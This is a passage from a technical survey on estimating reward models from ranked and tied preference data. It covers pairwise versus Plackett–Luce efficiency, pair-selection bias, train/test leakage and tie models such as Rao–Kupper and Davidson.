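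Zhu and colleagues conclude that the Plackett–Luce estimate is more efficient than the pairwise estimate in large samples, although their bounds for finite samples seem to favor the pairwise estimate. The bound on the Plackett–Luce estimate's squared error contains a factor of K⁴, which is 6,561 for nine responses, while the pairwise bound has no such factor. They say this probably reflects a loose analysis rather than a real disadvantage.

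Their simulation supports that reading. They drew three-dimensional features and true weights from a normal distribution, generated between 10 and 500 rankings of four or nine responses, and fitted the weights both ways. Both estimates converged. The Plackett–Luce estimate had the smaller error, and the difference was greater for nine responses than for four. They plot the errors without giving numbers, so the simulation confirms the direction of the effect but not the percentages.

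In one simulation, Han and Xu used lists of three to six items, with true rewards between −0.5 and 0.5. With 200 items and about 5,800 rankings, the average standard deviation was 0.131 for the pairwise estimate and 0.124 for Plackett–Luce, a difference of 5.6%. The equal-quality formulas also predict 5.6% for this mix of list lengths. In a second simulation, with all lists of length five, the difference was about 5%, while the formulas predict 4.2%. The predictions are close partly because the rewards span a narrow range, and even the best item beats the worst only 73% of the time.

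A difference this small is easily lost in the noise of a single dataset. In another set of simulations by Han and Xu, the pairwise estimate beat Plackett–Luce about one time in five, measured by the error of the worst-estimated reward. Their 95% intervals for the pairwise estimate, which used the correct variance, contained the true reward 95% of the time. Intervals that assumed independent pairs would have contained it only about 83% of the time, according to the equal-quality formula.

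Error bars are also easier to compute for the pairwise estimate. Its variance depends only on how the model ranks two or three items at a time, whereas Han and Xu's formula for Plackett–Luce averages over every possible order of each list. In their first simulation, computing the standard deviations took 0.9 seconds for the pairwise estimate and 48 seconds for Plackett–Luce. For 6,328 Hong Kong horse races with up to 14 runners, they used only the pairwise estimate because the Plackett–Luce calculation required too much computation. Training with Plackett–Luce avoids this problem because the loss for each observed ranking uses only that order.

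### Keeping only pairs that don't overlap

Engineers could avoid the correlation by using each response in only one pair, which Hajek and colleagues call independence-preserving breaking. This method divides the K responses into pairs at random and reads the winner of each pair from the ranking. Under Plackett–Luce, the outcomes of these pairs are independent, so the ordinary error bars are correct. However, nine responses give only four pairs.

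Hajek and colleagues prove upper bounds on the error of both methods when the lists are random. The bounds have the same form, and the one for non-overlapping pairs is √2 times as large, though the actual errors may differ by more or less than that. They conclude that the errors of both methods are within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

In the equal-quality calculation, a ranking of nine items has 10.8 effective pairs under full breaking and 4 under non-overlapping pairs, so discarding the other 32 pairs makes the variance 2.7 times as large. The ratio is 1.8 for rankings of four and approaches 3 for very long lists. The discarded pairs are largely redundant, but they still contain most of the information in a long ranking.

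A simulation by Hajek and colleagues supports this. They generated complete rankings of 1,024 items, divided each into shorter lists, and fitted the Plackett–Luce model to those. Going from complete rankings to separate pairs multiplied the mean squared error by about 4 when all the items were equally good. The formulas give the same figure for very long lists, because non-overlapping pairs have about 3 times the variance of full breaking, which has about 1/0.75 = 1.33 times the variance of Plackett–Luce, and 3 × 1.33 = 4. When rewards ranged from −2 to 2, the error grew about sixfold.

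Non-overlapping pairs make more sense when responses and judgements are easy to obtain. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and divided them into 300 disjoint pairs per prompt. A large reward model supplied the preferences, so there was no need to economize on annotators' reading time.

### How much weight a long list should have

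When every list has the same length, weighting lists by length only multiplies the loss by a constant, which does not move its minimum. When lengths vary, the weighting can move the minimum. If every pair counts equally, a ranking of nine items has six times the weight of a ranking of four, although it has only three times as many effective pairs (10.8 against 3.6).

When responses are equally good, the most precise method weights each pair from a list of K responses in proportion to 1/(K + 1), which cancels the extra variance from overlap. A pair from a list of nine then counts half as much as a pair from a list of four. Hajek and colleagues use 1/(K − 1), and the InstructGPT loss divides by the number of pairs in each list. The table compares these weightings for a dataset with equal numbers of four-response and nine-response rankings, where both kinds provide evidence about the same reward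 model parameters.

| Weight of each pair | Weight of a ranking of nine relative to one of four | Precision relative to the best weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 94% |
| 1/(K + 1) | 3 | 100% |
| 1/(K − 1) | 2.25 | 98% |
| 1/(K(K − 1)/2), as in InstructGPT | 1 | 75% |

In this example, weighting every prompt equally is the least precise choice because it gives the longer rankings too little weight. The combined estimate is no more precise than one from the rankings of nine alone.

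Weighting prompts equally still makes sense for two reasons. If the reward model cannot represent the true rewards, its errors depend on the weights, and counting every pair equally would favour whichever prompts happened to receive long lists. Annotators may also make errors that affect a whole ranking, such as misunderstanding the prompt. Such errors make the pairs more strongly correlated than Plackett–Luce implies, so a long ranking should get less extra weight than the table suggests.

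### Overfitting in neural reward models

The variance formulas assume that training reaches the minimum of the loss. A large neural network can memorise individual responses, so engineers usually stop training well before that point. How they present the pairs during training also matters.

In the longer version of their InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues report that shuffling all the pairs into one dataset caused the reward model to overfit within one epoch (a single pass through the data). They attribute this to each response in a list of K taking part in up to K − 1 separate gradient updates (adjustments to the model's weights), or eight for a list of nine. The model already tended to overfit after the first epoch, so repeating responses within an epoch had a similar effect to training for several.

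Their remedy was to treat all the pairs from a prompt as one batch element, so that they contribute to the same update. For example, at the start of training, when all nine rewards are about equal, the pairwise loss pushes the responses up or down in proportion to 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2, −3 and −4, from first place to last. The pushes on the fifth response cancel out. With shuffled pairs, separate updates push it up four times and down four times, and the network processes its text all eight times.

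Ouyang and colleagues write that the new procedure "achieves much improved validation accuracy and log loss", but they give no figures and don't isolate the cause. If a batch contains a fixed number of elements, counting a prompt's 36 pairs as one element greatly reduces the number of updates in an epoch. Dividing the loss by the number of pairs also reduces the influence of each pair. A model trained on shuffled pairs might also have overfitted less with a lower learning rate or fewer updates. A clean test would keep the total size of the updates constant and change only the grouping.

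A later experiment indirectly supports the idea that more data from the same prompt has limited value. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) trained reward models on solutions to mathematics questions. One series used all 11,000 questions with 5, 10, 20 or 40 solutions each, and another used 40 solutions per question but varied the number of questions from an eighth of the set upwards. For the same amount of training data, more questions consistently worked better than more solutions per question. When the models had to pick the best of several candidate solutions, this advantage grew with the number of candidates. Correlation within a prompt could explain part of this result, but a model trained on more questions also learns about more kinds of mathematics.

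Grouping by prompt can also be useful when the pairs don't overlap. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* used 600 comparisons from two complete prompt groups for each policy update, and enlarged the dataset only by adding prompts, keeping 300 comparisons for each.

### Splitting the data for testing

Engineers detect overfitting by testing the reward model on data not used in training. If they shuffle the pairs before splitting them into training and test sets, pairs from the same ranking end up in both sets, and the test becomes much too easy.

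Suppose a random 10% of the pairs from rankings of nine responses go into the test set. If A beats B and B beats C in the training set, any rewards that fit those two pairs must also put A above C. On average, at least 73% of the test pairs follow from two training pairs in this way. The main exceptions are pairs of neighbours in the ranking, which have the same results against every other response.

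A model that had memorised the training pairs would get that 73% right and could guess the others, for an accuracy of about 87%, yet it might do no better than chance on responses to new prompts. InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so an unusually high test accuracy may be a sign of leakage. Training for longer could even raise this accuracy, so the test would not reveal the overfitting it was meant to detect.

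Keeping all of a prompt's pairs on the same side of the split removes this problem. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* follows the same principle by evaluating on 128 prompts that do not appear in training.

A split by prompt may still overestimate performance for new users or new annotators. When Ouyang and colleagues evaluated their finished language models on prompts from OpenAI's customers, they used only customers with no prompts in the training data. To test their reward models on new annotators, they divided the annotators into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6 ± 0.9% for held-out annotators, compared with 72.4 ± 0.4% for annotators whose rankings were used in training.

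A test set of a thousand pairs can come from just 28 rankings of nine items, so error bars on test accuracy and calibration measures should treat each ranking as one observation.

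## Partial rankings and the choice of which pairs to keep

Many current recipes keep only one pair per prompt, and annotators often name a favourite instead of ranking the whole list. Using fewer pairs does not bias the rewards if engineers pick them at random. But picking pairs by their places in the annotator's ranking, such as the best against the worst, can bias the rewards even when annotators follow the Plackett–Luce model exactly.

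### How selection by rank changes the odds

In the example with strengths 4, 2 and 1, the true odds are 2 to 1 for A over B, 4 to 1 for A over C, and 2 to 1 for B over C. All six ranking probabilities are multiples of 1/105, so 105 typical rankings would contain these orders:

| A, B, C | A, C, B | B, A, C | B, C, A | C, A, B | C, B, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 24 | 6 | 10 | 5 |

Suppose engineers keep only pairs with neighbouring ranks. A comes directly above B in 40 + 10 = 50 rankings and directly below it in 24 + 5 = 29, so the odds of A over B are 1.72 instead of 2. The odds of A over C are 44 to 16, or 2.75, and the odds of B over C are 46 to 25, or 1.84.

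If engineers keep only the best-versus-worst pair from each ranking, A beats C in 40 pairs and loses in 5, so the odds of A over C are 8 instead of 4. The odds are 20 to 6, or 3.33, for A over B and 24 to 10, or 2.4, for B over C.

Keeping only the pairs that compare the top-ranked response with each of the others recovers the true odds. A comes first in 60 rankings, B in 30 and C in 15, and each first place counts as a win over both other responses. The odds are therefore 60 to 30 for A over B, 60 to 15 for A over C, and 30 to 15 for B over C.

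The table adds some other selections, along with the strengths that the pairwise loss would learn from unlimited data of each kind.

| Pairs kept | A over B | A over C | B over C | Learned strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4, 2, 1 |
| Best against every other | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4, 2, 1 |
| Best against a random other | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4, 2, 1 |
| Bottom two ranks | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4, 2, 1 |
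| Neighbouring ranks | 1.72 | 2.75 | 1.84 | 2.9, 1.8, 1 |
| Top two ranks | 1.67 | 2 | 1.2 | 2, 1.2, 1 |
| Every other against worst | 2.73 | 5.82 | 2.13 | 5.8, 2.1, 1 |
| Best against worst | 3.33 | 8 | 2.4 | 8, 2.4, 1 |

Whether a selection rule keeps the comparison between A and C depends on where B ranks. B falls between them in 40 of the 84 rankings where A is above C, but in only 5 of the 21 where C is above A. Best-against-worst selection keeps the comparison only in these cases, so it keeps A's wins at twice the rate of C's. Neighbouring-rank selection drops the same cases, so it keeps a larger share of C's wins than of A's.

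Best-against-worst selection also stretches the rewards unevenly. It makes the gap between A and B 1.74 times as large as it should be, but the gap between B and C only 1.26 times as large. This can change what reinforcement learning favours. Under the true rewards, a language model earns an average of 0.69 whether it always answers with B or answers with A half the time and C half the time. Under the best-against-worst rewards, always answering with B earns 0.88 and mixing A and C equally earns an average of 1.04, so training would favour the riskier behaviour.

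The size of the distortion depends on the other responses on the list. If B were far stronger than A and C, the best-against-worst odds of A over C would be close to the true value of 4, and if B were far weaker, they would approach 16. A reward model scores each response independently of the others, so it can only learn an average of these cases.

Longer lists make the problem worse. Suppose one response has strength 2 and every other response on a list of K has strength 1. The stronger response's true odds against any other are 2 to 1, but its odds in best-against-worst pairs are K to 1, or 9 to 1 for a list of nine.

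### The rule for consistent selections

Azari Soufiani and colleagues (2014) give the general rule for complete Plackett–Luce rankings. If a selection compares a rank with any lower rank, it must compare that rank with all lower ranks. With four items, for example, a selection that compares first place with fourth must also compare first place with second and third. Zhao and Xia prove the same rule for the pairwise log loss, with equal weights for all comparisons between a given rank and the ranks below it. Different ranks can have different weights, including zero.

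The rule follows from the stage-by-stage choices in Plackett–Luce, where the odds of choosing one remaining response over another equal the ratio of their strengths. Comparing the response chosen at one stage with all those left behind uses only that choice, but comparing it only with the response eventually ranked last also depends on later choices, which are related to the strengths too.

Pairing the best response with a random other obeys the rule on average, because each lower rank has the same chance of selection. The bottom two ranks also obey it, since the second-last rank has only one rank below it. The top two ranks break it whenever the list has three or more responses. (An example in the 2014 paper says that the top two ranks are the consistent single pair for Plackett–Luce, but this contradicts the paper's own theorem.)

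The rule is specific to Plackett–Luce. Azari Soufiani and colleagues show that full breaking is the only consistent selection when annotators rank by utilities with normally distributed noise. If annotators build the ranking from the bottom, using Plackett–Luce-like choices to remove the worst remaining response each time, the rule reverses, and a rank compared with any higher rank must be compared with all higher ranks. Full breaking is consistent in all three cases if the pairwise model matches the noise, so it is the safest choice when engineers are unsure how annotators rank.

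Engineers may also weight pairs according to which responses they contain. Zhao and Xia prove that this is harmless if the weight is the same whichever response wins and the weighted pairs still connect all the responses. The *CantoneseLLM v2* recipe fails the first condition because it keeps a pair only if the chosen response has the longer final answer, so the remaining pairs always favour length.

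### Separators and weights

When an annotator gives only a partial ranking, Khetan and Oh use separators to decide which pairs to keep. A separator is an item that the annotator has ranked against every other item and that has at least one item below it. In their six-item example, the annotator puts a first, then b, c and d as a group, then e, then f. Within the group, the annotator says only that b beats c, so the separators are a and e.

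Their consistent method keeps six pairs: a against each of the other five items, and e against f. It drops the other seven of the 13 readable pairs, including b against c, even though the annotator stated that preference. If annotators name only the worst response, there is no separator, so the method keeps no pairs.

The consistency proof assumes that the form of the answer is fixed in advance, for example by a question that asks for the best and fourth-best responses. It does not cover annotators who choose which parts of the ranking to leave out, since their choice may depend on the responses.

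Estimates are consistent as long as all pairs within a rank get equal weight, but some choices of weight make them more precise. Khetan and Oh weight each pair by 1/(K − p) for a separator at rank p in a list of K items. The separator has K − p pairs, so its total weight is 1 however many items are below it. Choosing the best of nine responses, for example, gives eight pairs, each with weight 1/8.

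These weights also improve the pairwise loss for complete rankings. When nine responses are equally good, they raise its efficiency relative to Plackett–Luce from 87.5% to 96.8%. Weights of 1/(K − p + 1) would raise it to 100%, because the slope of the pairwise loss at equal rewards would then be exactly half that of the Plackett–Luce loss.

Khetan and Oh tested their method on simulated Plackett–Luce data with 1,024 items whose rewards ranged from −2 to 2. In one experiment, each annotator saw 128 random items, and each answer had separators at eight random ranks. The consistent method's error fell in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of annotators. A naive method that used the same number of readable pairs, chosen at random, was inconsistent. Khetan and Oh note that an inconsistent method can still have a smaller error in small samples because its estimates vary less.

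Another experiment mixed long and short lists. In it, 1,024 annotators ranked their top eight out of 128 items, and 81,920 others chose the better of two. Weighting all pairs equally gave a mean squared error about ten times as large as using the 1/(K − p) weights. The long lists produced about a million pairs, twelve times as many as the short ones, so they dominated the equally weighted estimate even though the short lists contained most of the information.

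The positions of the separators also affect which items are estimated well. When annotators ranked only the bottom eight of 128 items, about 200 of the strongest items never appeared in a usable comparison. The overall error barely fell with more data, although the estimates for the weakest 400 items kept improving.

The advantage is less clear on real preferences. Khetan and Oh kept only the top five from each of 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They measured how well the estimated order agreed with people's rankings, on a scale from −1 to 1. Their method scored 0.200, maximum likelihood 0.217 and the Borda count 0.295. None of these methods directly maximises that measure, but the result shows that consistency under Plackett–Luce does not guarantee the best order for real annotators.

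### When the observed ranks vary

In *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data*, Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso (2017) model data produced when a person forms a complete ranking and a random process then reveals the items at certain ranks and hides the rest. They call this rank-dependent coarsening. The ranks revealed can be fixed, such as the top two, or vary from one occasion to the next. If every pair of ranks is equally likely to appear, there is no bias, because choosing ranks at random is the same as choosing items at random.

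Their worked example has three items with strengths 14, 5 and 1, and only the top two ranks are observed. The true odds are 2.8 for the first item over the second, 14 for the first over the third, and 5 for the second over the third. The observed odds are 2.5, 3.17 and 1.27. The odds fall sharply for both pairs that include the third item, but the stronger item is still the favourite in every pair.

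Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues prove that under Plackett–Luce, whichever pairs of ranks the process reveals, the item more likely to rank higher in a pair remains more likely to do so when that pair appears in the data. With enough data, counting how many opponents each item usually beats therefore gives the right order. In their simulations, fitting Bradley–Terry also recovered the order, but they did not prove that it always does.

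Selecting pairs by rank may therefore be good enough for picking the best of several candidates, but the theorem does not guarantee that it preserves the reward gaps that matter in reinforcement learning.

The order can even reverse if annotators do not follow Plackett–Luce. In a second example, one item comes first in 80% of rankings and last in the other 20%. If the process reveals only the items in second and third place, this item appears only when it comes last, so it loses every observed comparison.

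In the simulations, the order was hardest to recover from neighbouring ranks and easier when the observed ranks were further apart. Keeping all the pairs from each ranking worked better than keeping one. With the sushi data, Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues took one pair from each person's ranking, either always from the same two ranks or from two random ranks. Over 100 repetitions, random ranks gave orders closer to those from the complete data.

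### Common kinds of preference data

An annotator who names only the best of K responses gives K − 1 usable pairs, each with the winner preferred to one of the others. *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Do not Repeat the Moves* (2024), a paper on choosing which products to offer customers, uses the same conversion to estimate pairwise odds. Its guarantee holds even when the lists are random and depend on earlier lists, because each list is selected without using the annotator's choice from it.

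Choosing the best of nine equally good responses gives eight pairs, but because these pairs overlap, together they provide only about as much information as 1.8 separate comparisons.

A top-k list also obeys the rule if each ranked response beats everything below it, including the unranked responses. Ranking the top three of nine equally good responses is worth about 5.2 separate comparisons, nearly three times as much as choosing only the best one. Saha and Gopalan (2019), in *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model*, find a similar gain when the goal is to identify the best item. Ranking the top m items instead of naming one reduces the number of questions needed by a factor of about m.

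The usual mistake with top-k lists is to discard the unranked responses and keep only the pairs within the top k. With k = 2, this is the top-two selection from the table, which halves the gap between A and C. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) gives different probabilities for a person's top two out of four restaurants and for an order of two restaurants when the person has no opinion on the others. Both answers might appear in a file as "A above B", so the dataset needs to record what else the annotator considered. The top-k probability can also be used directly as a listwise loss.

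Best–worst questions ask for the best and the worst response on a list. With four responses, the answer determines the order of every pair except the middle two, so five of the six pairs are known. The separator rule keeps only the three pairs that contain the best response. If one response has strength 2 and the other three have strength 1, these three pairs give the correct odds of 2 to 1. Using all five pairs gives 2.1 to 1, while using only the best against the worst gives 4 to 1. Discarding the middle responses therefore distorts the odds much more than including the two pairs that the rule excludes.

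Binarised preference sets keep one chosen and one rejected response from several rated ones. UltraFeedback's best-vs-random pairs obey the rule if the ratings order responses as Plackett–Luce describes, apart from any responses tied for best. Other datasets reuse UltraFeedback's prompts but select pairs differently. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) describe the conventional method as pairing the best and worst of several new responses, often five, scored by a reward model. The *LLM-jp-4* recipe uses a similar selection. Both methods break the rule, though the resulting files look the same as UltraFeedback's.

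### Wide margins and label noise

Engineers often choose pairs with a wide margin because their labels are more reliable. In the running example, the label matches the true order in 80% of best-against-worst pairs, compared with 71% of all pairs and 67% of neighbouring pairs. Simulations by Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues suggest that cleaner labels may make the right order easier to learn when data is limited.

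But these selections remove a larger share of the weaker response's wins, which makes the learned gap larger. This also happens when engineers filter pairs by the difference between two noisy scores. Suppose that each score is the true reward plus the kind of noise that produces Plackett–Luce rankings. If g is the true gap and engineers keep only pairs whose scores differ by at least t, the odds in favour of the better response are

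odds = (1 + e^(t+g)) / (1 + e^(t−g))

With no filter, t is 0 and the formula gives the true odds, e^g. If the true odds are 2, the formula gives 2.7 at t = 1 and 3.4 at t = 2. As the threshold increases, the result approaches 4, the square of the true odds, so the filter can at most double the learned gap. The discarded pairs are noisy because when two scores are almost equal, either response is about equally likely to have the higher one, whatever their true rewards. They still belong in the data if the reward model is meant to predict how often annotators disagree.

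Some noise is unrelated to such disagreement, for example when a judge's output is garbled. Removing the affected pairs can bring the rewards closer to the truth. But a margin filter does not distinguish this noise from differences of opinion, so it removes both.

Experiments on pair selection mostly measure the quality of the language model after DPO. Xiao and colleagues trained four models from the Llama and Mistral families on prompts from UltraFeedback. They sampled between 5 and 200 responses per prompt and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. Sampling more responses did not steadily improve the models, and some got worse.

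They then took 200 responses per prompt and selected seven points in the score distribution: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and the points one and two standard deviations above and below the mean. Training each of the four models on each of the 21 possible pairings gave 84 models. They compared these on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions, using a win rate adjusted for response length.

Pairing responses two standard deviations above the mean with responses two below usually worked best. It gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a win rate of 48.18%, about 3 percentage points higher than the conventional method. When the second response was instead one standard deviation above the mean, the win rate was only 34.63%. Maximum-against-minimum pairs had the lowest training loss but not the best results, which Xiao and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting.

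This supports keeping pairs with wide margins over pairs with narrow ones, but not pairs with the widest possible margins. The experiment does not directly test the bias in the table, because the scores came from a fixed reward model that would always order the same two responses the same way. It measures which pairs are useful for training, and a language model can improve even if its implied reward gaps are wrong.

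He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, also favour moderate margins. They had a language model rate eight responses per prompt from 0 to 9, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on 30,000 pairs. Margins of 2 or 3 points worked best. Better pair selection raised the average over six benchmarks by 2.46 points, but this gain also includes the effects of choosing higher-scoring responses and mixing responses from different models. Prompts worked better when different models' responses had similar scores, so a wider spread of quality is not always more useful.

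*Ada-RS* (2026) keeps each candidate pair with a probability that depends on its reward gap, instead of using a sharp threshold. But if the same noisy scores determine both the gap and the winner, favouring larger gaps still spreads the learned rewards too far apart.

Zhao and Xia instead favoured close pairs. They first estimated the rewards with Khetan and Oh's method, then fitted them again with more weight on pairs whose estimated rewards were close. In simulations with ten items and 50,000 trials, this gave more precise estimates than the first step alone when there were many rankings. The method remained consistent because the weights depended on the estimated gap, not on which item won a particular comparison.

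Engineers can use the same principle to select pairs by margin without biasing the rewards. They can choose the pairs using one set of scores, then ask an independent annotator which response is better. The new label does not affect the selection, so its odds match the true rewards for that pair. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for reward models in counselling dialogues, partly follows this approach. It pairs a counsellor's original response with one from a language model and keeps only pairs with moderate differences in quality. Three licensed practitioners then judged 200 of these pairs afresh, and preferred the counsellor's response in 86%, 92% and 94% of them. The benchmark's own labels always favour the counsellor, so they do not record the practitioners' disagreement in the other 6% to 14%.

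## Ties

Annotators who rank several responses often judge two of them equal. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports that 17.0% of pairs in UltraFeedback have identical scores, and that users declared a tie 29.4% of the time in a public set of Chatbot Arena conversations. The Bradley–Terry model has no outcome for a tie, so engineers have to decide what to do with these pairs. Their decision can change the learned reward gaps by a factor of 1.7, even if every annotator sees only two responses at a time.

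A dataset can use the same tie label for three different cases. The two responses may be equally good, as with two correct answers to a simple factual question. One response may be better by too little for the annotator to notice. Or the annotator may be undecided, perhaps because one response is more accurate and the other clearer, or because they don't know the subject well enough to judge. Equal quality implies equal rewards and an unnoticed difference implies close ones, but indecision implies little about how far apart the rewards should be.

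### Forbidding, dropping and splitting ties

Suppose 40% of annotators prefer A, 20% prefer B and 40% call it a tie. Dropping the ties leaves odds of 40 to 20 for A, so a model trained with the pairwise loss learns a reward gap of ln 2, or about 0.69. The InstructGPT team dropped ties, and some recipes also drop weak preferences. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan et al., 2024) reports that annotators for Meta's Llama 3 chose among four strengths of preference, but training used only the two strongest and treated them alike.

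Another option is to count a tie as half a win for each response. The odds become 60 to 40, and the learned reward gap is ln 1.5, or 0.41. The loss for a tied pair is then the average of the losses for the two possible outcomes. This average is smallest when the rewards are equal, so each tie moves the two rewards closer.

If the annotation form forbids ties, the result depends on how the undecided 40% choose. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, assume that undecided annotators choose at random, which gives 60 to 40 again and a gap of 0.41. But these annotators might follow a faint preference or pick the response shown first. Software can also force the choice. Guo and colleagues found that 12.1% of the pairs in a binarised version of UltraFeedback have equal scores, though the dataset marks one response in each pair as preferred.

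### The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models

The remaining option is to give ties their own probability. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes and compares the two standard statistical methods for doing this.

Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, assumes that annotators perceive the difference between two responses with some noise, and declare a tie unless the perceived difference exceeds a threshold α. With θ = e^α, the probabilities are

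P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + θ s_j)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) s_i s_j / [(s_i + θ s_j)(θ s_i + s_j)]

The first formula equals σ(r_i − r_j − α), which is Bradley–Terry with the threshold subtracted from the reward gap. If θ is 1, ties never happen.

Davidson's model, from 1970, instead requires that the odds among decided comparisons stay at s_i to s_j. It makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

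P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j + δ√(s_i s_j))

P(tie) = δ√(s_i s_j) / (s_i + s_j + δ√(s_i s_j))

In the example, Davidson's model gives A twice the strength of B, because twice as many annotators prefer A as prefer B. The gap is therefore 0.69, the same as when engineers drop ties, and δ is 1.41.

In the Rao–Kupper model, g is the gap. A wins 40% of the time, so σ(g − α) = 0.4 and g − α = −0.41. B wins 20% of the time, so σ(−g − α) = 0.2 and −g − α = −1.39. Solving the two equations gives g = 0.49 and α = 0.90.

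| Treatment | Estimated reward gap | Implied chance that A beats B, without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Drop ties | 0.69 | 67% |
| Davidson | 0.69 | 67% |
| Rao–Kupper | 0.49 | 62% |
| Half a win each | 0.41 | 60% |
| Forbid ties, undecided annotators choose at random | 0.41 | 60% |

The treatment of ties thus sets the scale of the rewards. Both tie models fit these three percentages perfectly, so this pair alone can't show which is right, but pairs with wider gaps could. With the example's parameters and a true gap of 4, Rao–Kupper predicts ties in 4% of comparisons and Davidson in 16%.

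Liu, Ge and Zhu work out the cost of forbidding ties if Rao–Kupper is the correct model and undecided annotators choose at random. The Bradley–Terry loss then learns

learned gap = g + ln[ (2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−g)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−g)) ]

The second term always has the opposite sign to g, so the learned gap is too small. In the example, the gap falls from 0.49 to 0.41. The error never exceeds ln[(1 + θ²)/(2θ)], which is 0.36 here, so it matters most for responses that are close in quality.

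For small reward gaps, the distortion can be approximated from t, the share of comparisons between equally good responses that end in a tie. If Davidson's model is correct, dropping ties leaves the gaps unchanged, while counting them as half wins multiplies the gaps by 1 − t. If the Rao–Kupper model is correct, dropping ties multiplies the gaps by 1 + t, and counting them as half wins multiplies the gaps by 1 − t². With t at 40%, half wins shrink the gaps to 60% of their true size under Davidson's model and to 84% under Rao–Kupper, where dropping ties stretches them by 40%.

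### When tie rates differ between prompts

If every kind of prompt had the same tie rate, the error would multiply all rewards by roughly the same factor. Responses would keep their order, and engineers could partly compensate by rescaling the rewards. When tie rates differ, the factor varies by kind of prompt, so no single rescaling can correct it.

The next table shows three kinds of prompt. In each, annotators who have a preference choose A over B by 2 to 1, but the share of ties varies. The last two columns use one tie parameter for all three, set to fit the middle row.

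| Prefer A, prefer B, tie | Drop ties | Half wins | Rao–Kupper, fitted separately | Davidson, shared δ | Rao–Kupper, shared θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 1.06 | 0.93 |
| 40%, 20%, 40% | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 20%, 10%, 70% | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

When ties count as half wins, the gap on prompts with few ties is three times the gap on prompts with many. Reinforcement learning would then increase reward more by improving responses to the prompts with few ties, so it would favour the qualities that matter on those prompts. For instance, if easy factual questions produce most of the ties, style on open-ended prompts could count for more than accuracy on factual ones.

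Whether a small reward gap is a distortion depends on why annotators report ties. If 70% of them report a tie because the responses are almost equally good, a small gap is right, and dropping the ties exaggerates the opinion of the other 30%. If they report a tie because they can't check the answers, the small gap reflects the annotators' limits rather than the quality of the responses.

The shared parameters further increase the contrast between prompts. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, point out that the strength estimates in Davidson's model depend on each item's wins plus half its ties. When engineers fit the model to a single pair, δ is free to match the tie rate, so the model gives the same answer as dropping ties. When δ is the same for every prompt, the model can fit an unusually high tie rate only by estimating that the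 responses are close in strength.

Experiments with language models normally fix the parameter in advance. Chen and colleagues choose values that make equally good responses tie half the time. Guo and colleagues set α to 0.5 in their main experiments, which implies that equally good responses tie 24% of the time. Liu, Ge and Zhu mostly use θ = 5, which implies a tie rate of 67% for such responses.

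Tie rates vary with the prompt. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three Chatbot Arena datasets in which 30–40% of votes were ties. They had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on prompts rated 0 for difficulty, and 1.35 times as likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. This contrast is milder than the one in the table. If the tie rate rose from 35% to 48% and the decided votes still favoured A by 2 to 1, counting ties as half wins would reduce the learned reward gap from 0.44 to 0.35.

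Tang and colleagues also tested whether ties help to rate the language models themselves. For each of four rating systems, they went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings before updating them. The systems included Elo, which is used in chess, and an online version of Bradley–Terry that treats a tie as one win and one loss. Skipping the updates for ties improved accuracy by a relative 3.0% for Elo and 1.1% for Bradley–Terry, even though the test still included ties. Omitting the same number of votes at random made almost no difference. Models with similar ratings were hardly more likely to tie than those with different ratings, except at the largest differences.

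That last result conflicts with both tie models, which predict the most ties between equals. But Arena rates language models, while a reward model scores individual responses. A strong and a weak language model can both answer an easy question perfectly. Their tie is weak evidence of their general ability, but it correctly indicates that the two responses deserve similar rewards. The case for ignoring ties on a leaderboard therefore doesn't apply directly to reward models.

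### Ties within longer rankings

Dropping ties from a ranking of several responses removes only some of its pairs. If an annotator ranks A and B equally, with C below them, "A beats C" and "B beats C" remain, but the pair of A and B is dropped. Which pairs are kept therefore depends on how the annotator ranked the responses, and this can bias the estimates just as selecting pairs by rank does.

Firth and colleagues extend Davidson's model to choices from more than two items. The annotator may pick one item or several as joint best, and the probability of picking a particular group of t items is proportional to

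δ_t × (product of their strengths)^(1/t)

where δ_1 is 1 and the other values of δ determine how common ties of each size are. Turner, van Etten and colleagues (2018), in *Modelling rankings in R*, describe PlackettLuce, a package for the statistical language R that applies this rule at every stage of a ranking. Turner, Kosmidis and Firth (2026) still maintain the package and released version 0.4.5 in March.

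Under the rule, dropping ties can be harmless for separate pairs and still bias rankings. For example, suppose responses A, B and C have strengths 4, 2 and 1, δ_2 is 1, and three-way ties are not allowed. If annotators saw only two responses at a time, dropping ties would leave the correct odds of 2 for A over B, 4 for A over C and 2 for B over C. If they rank all three, splitting each ranking into all its pairs and dropping the tied ones gives odds of 1.77, 2.95 and 1.70.

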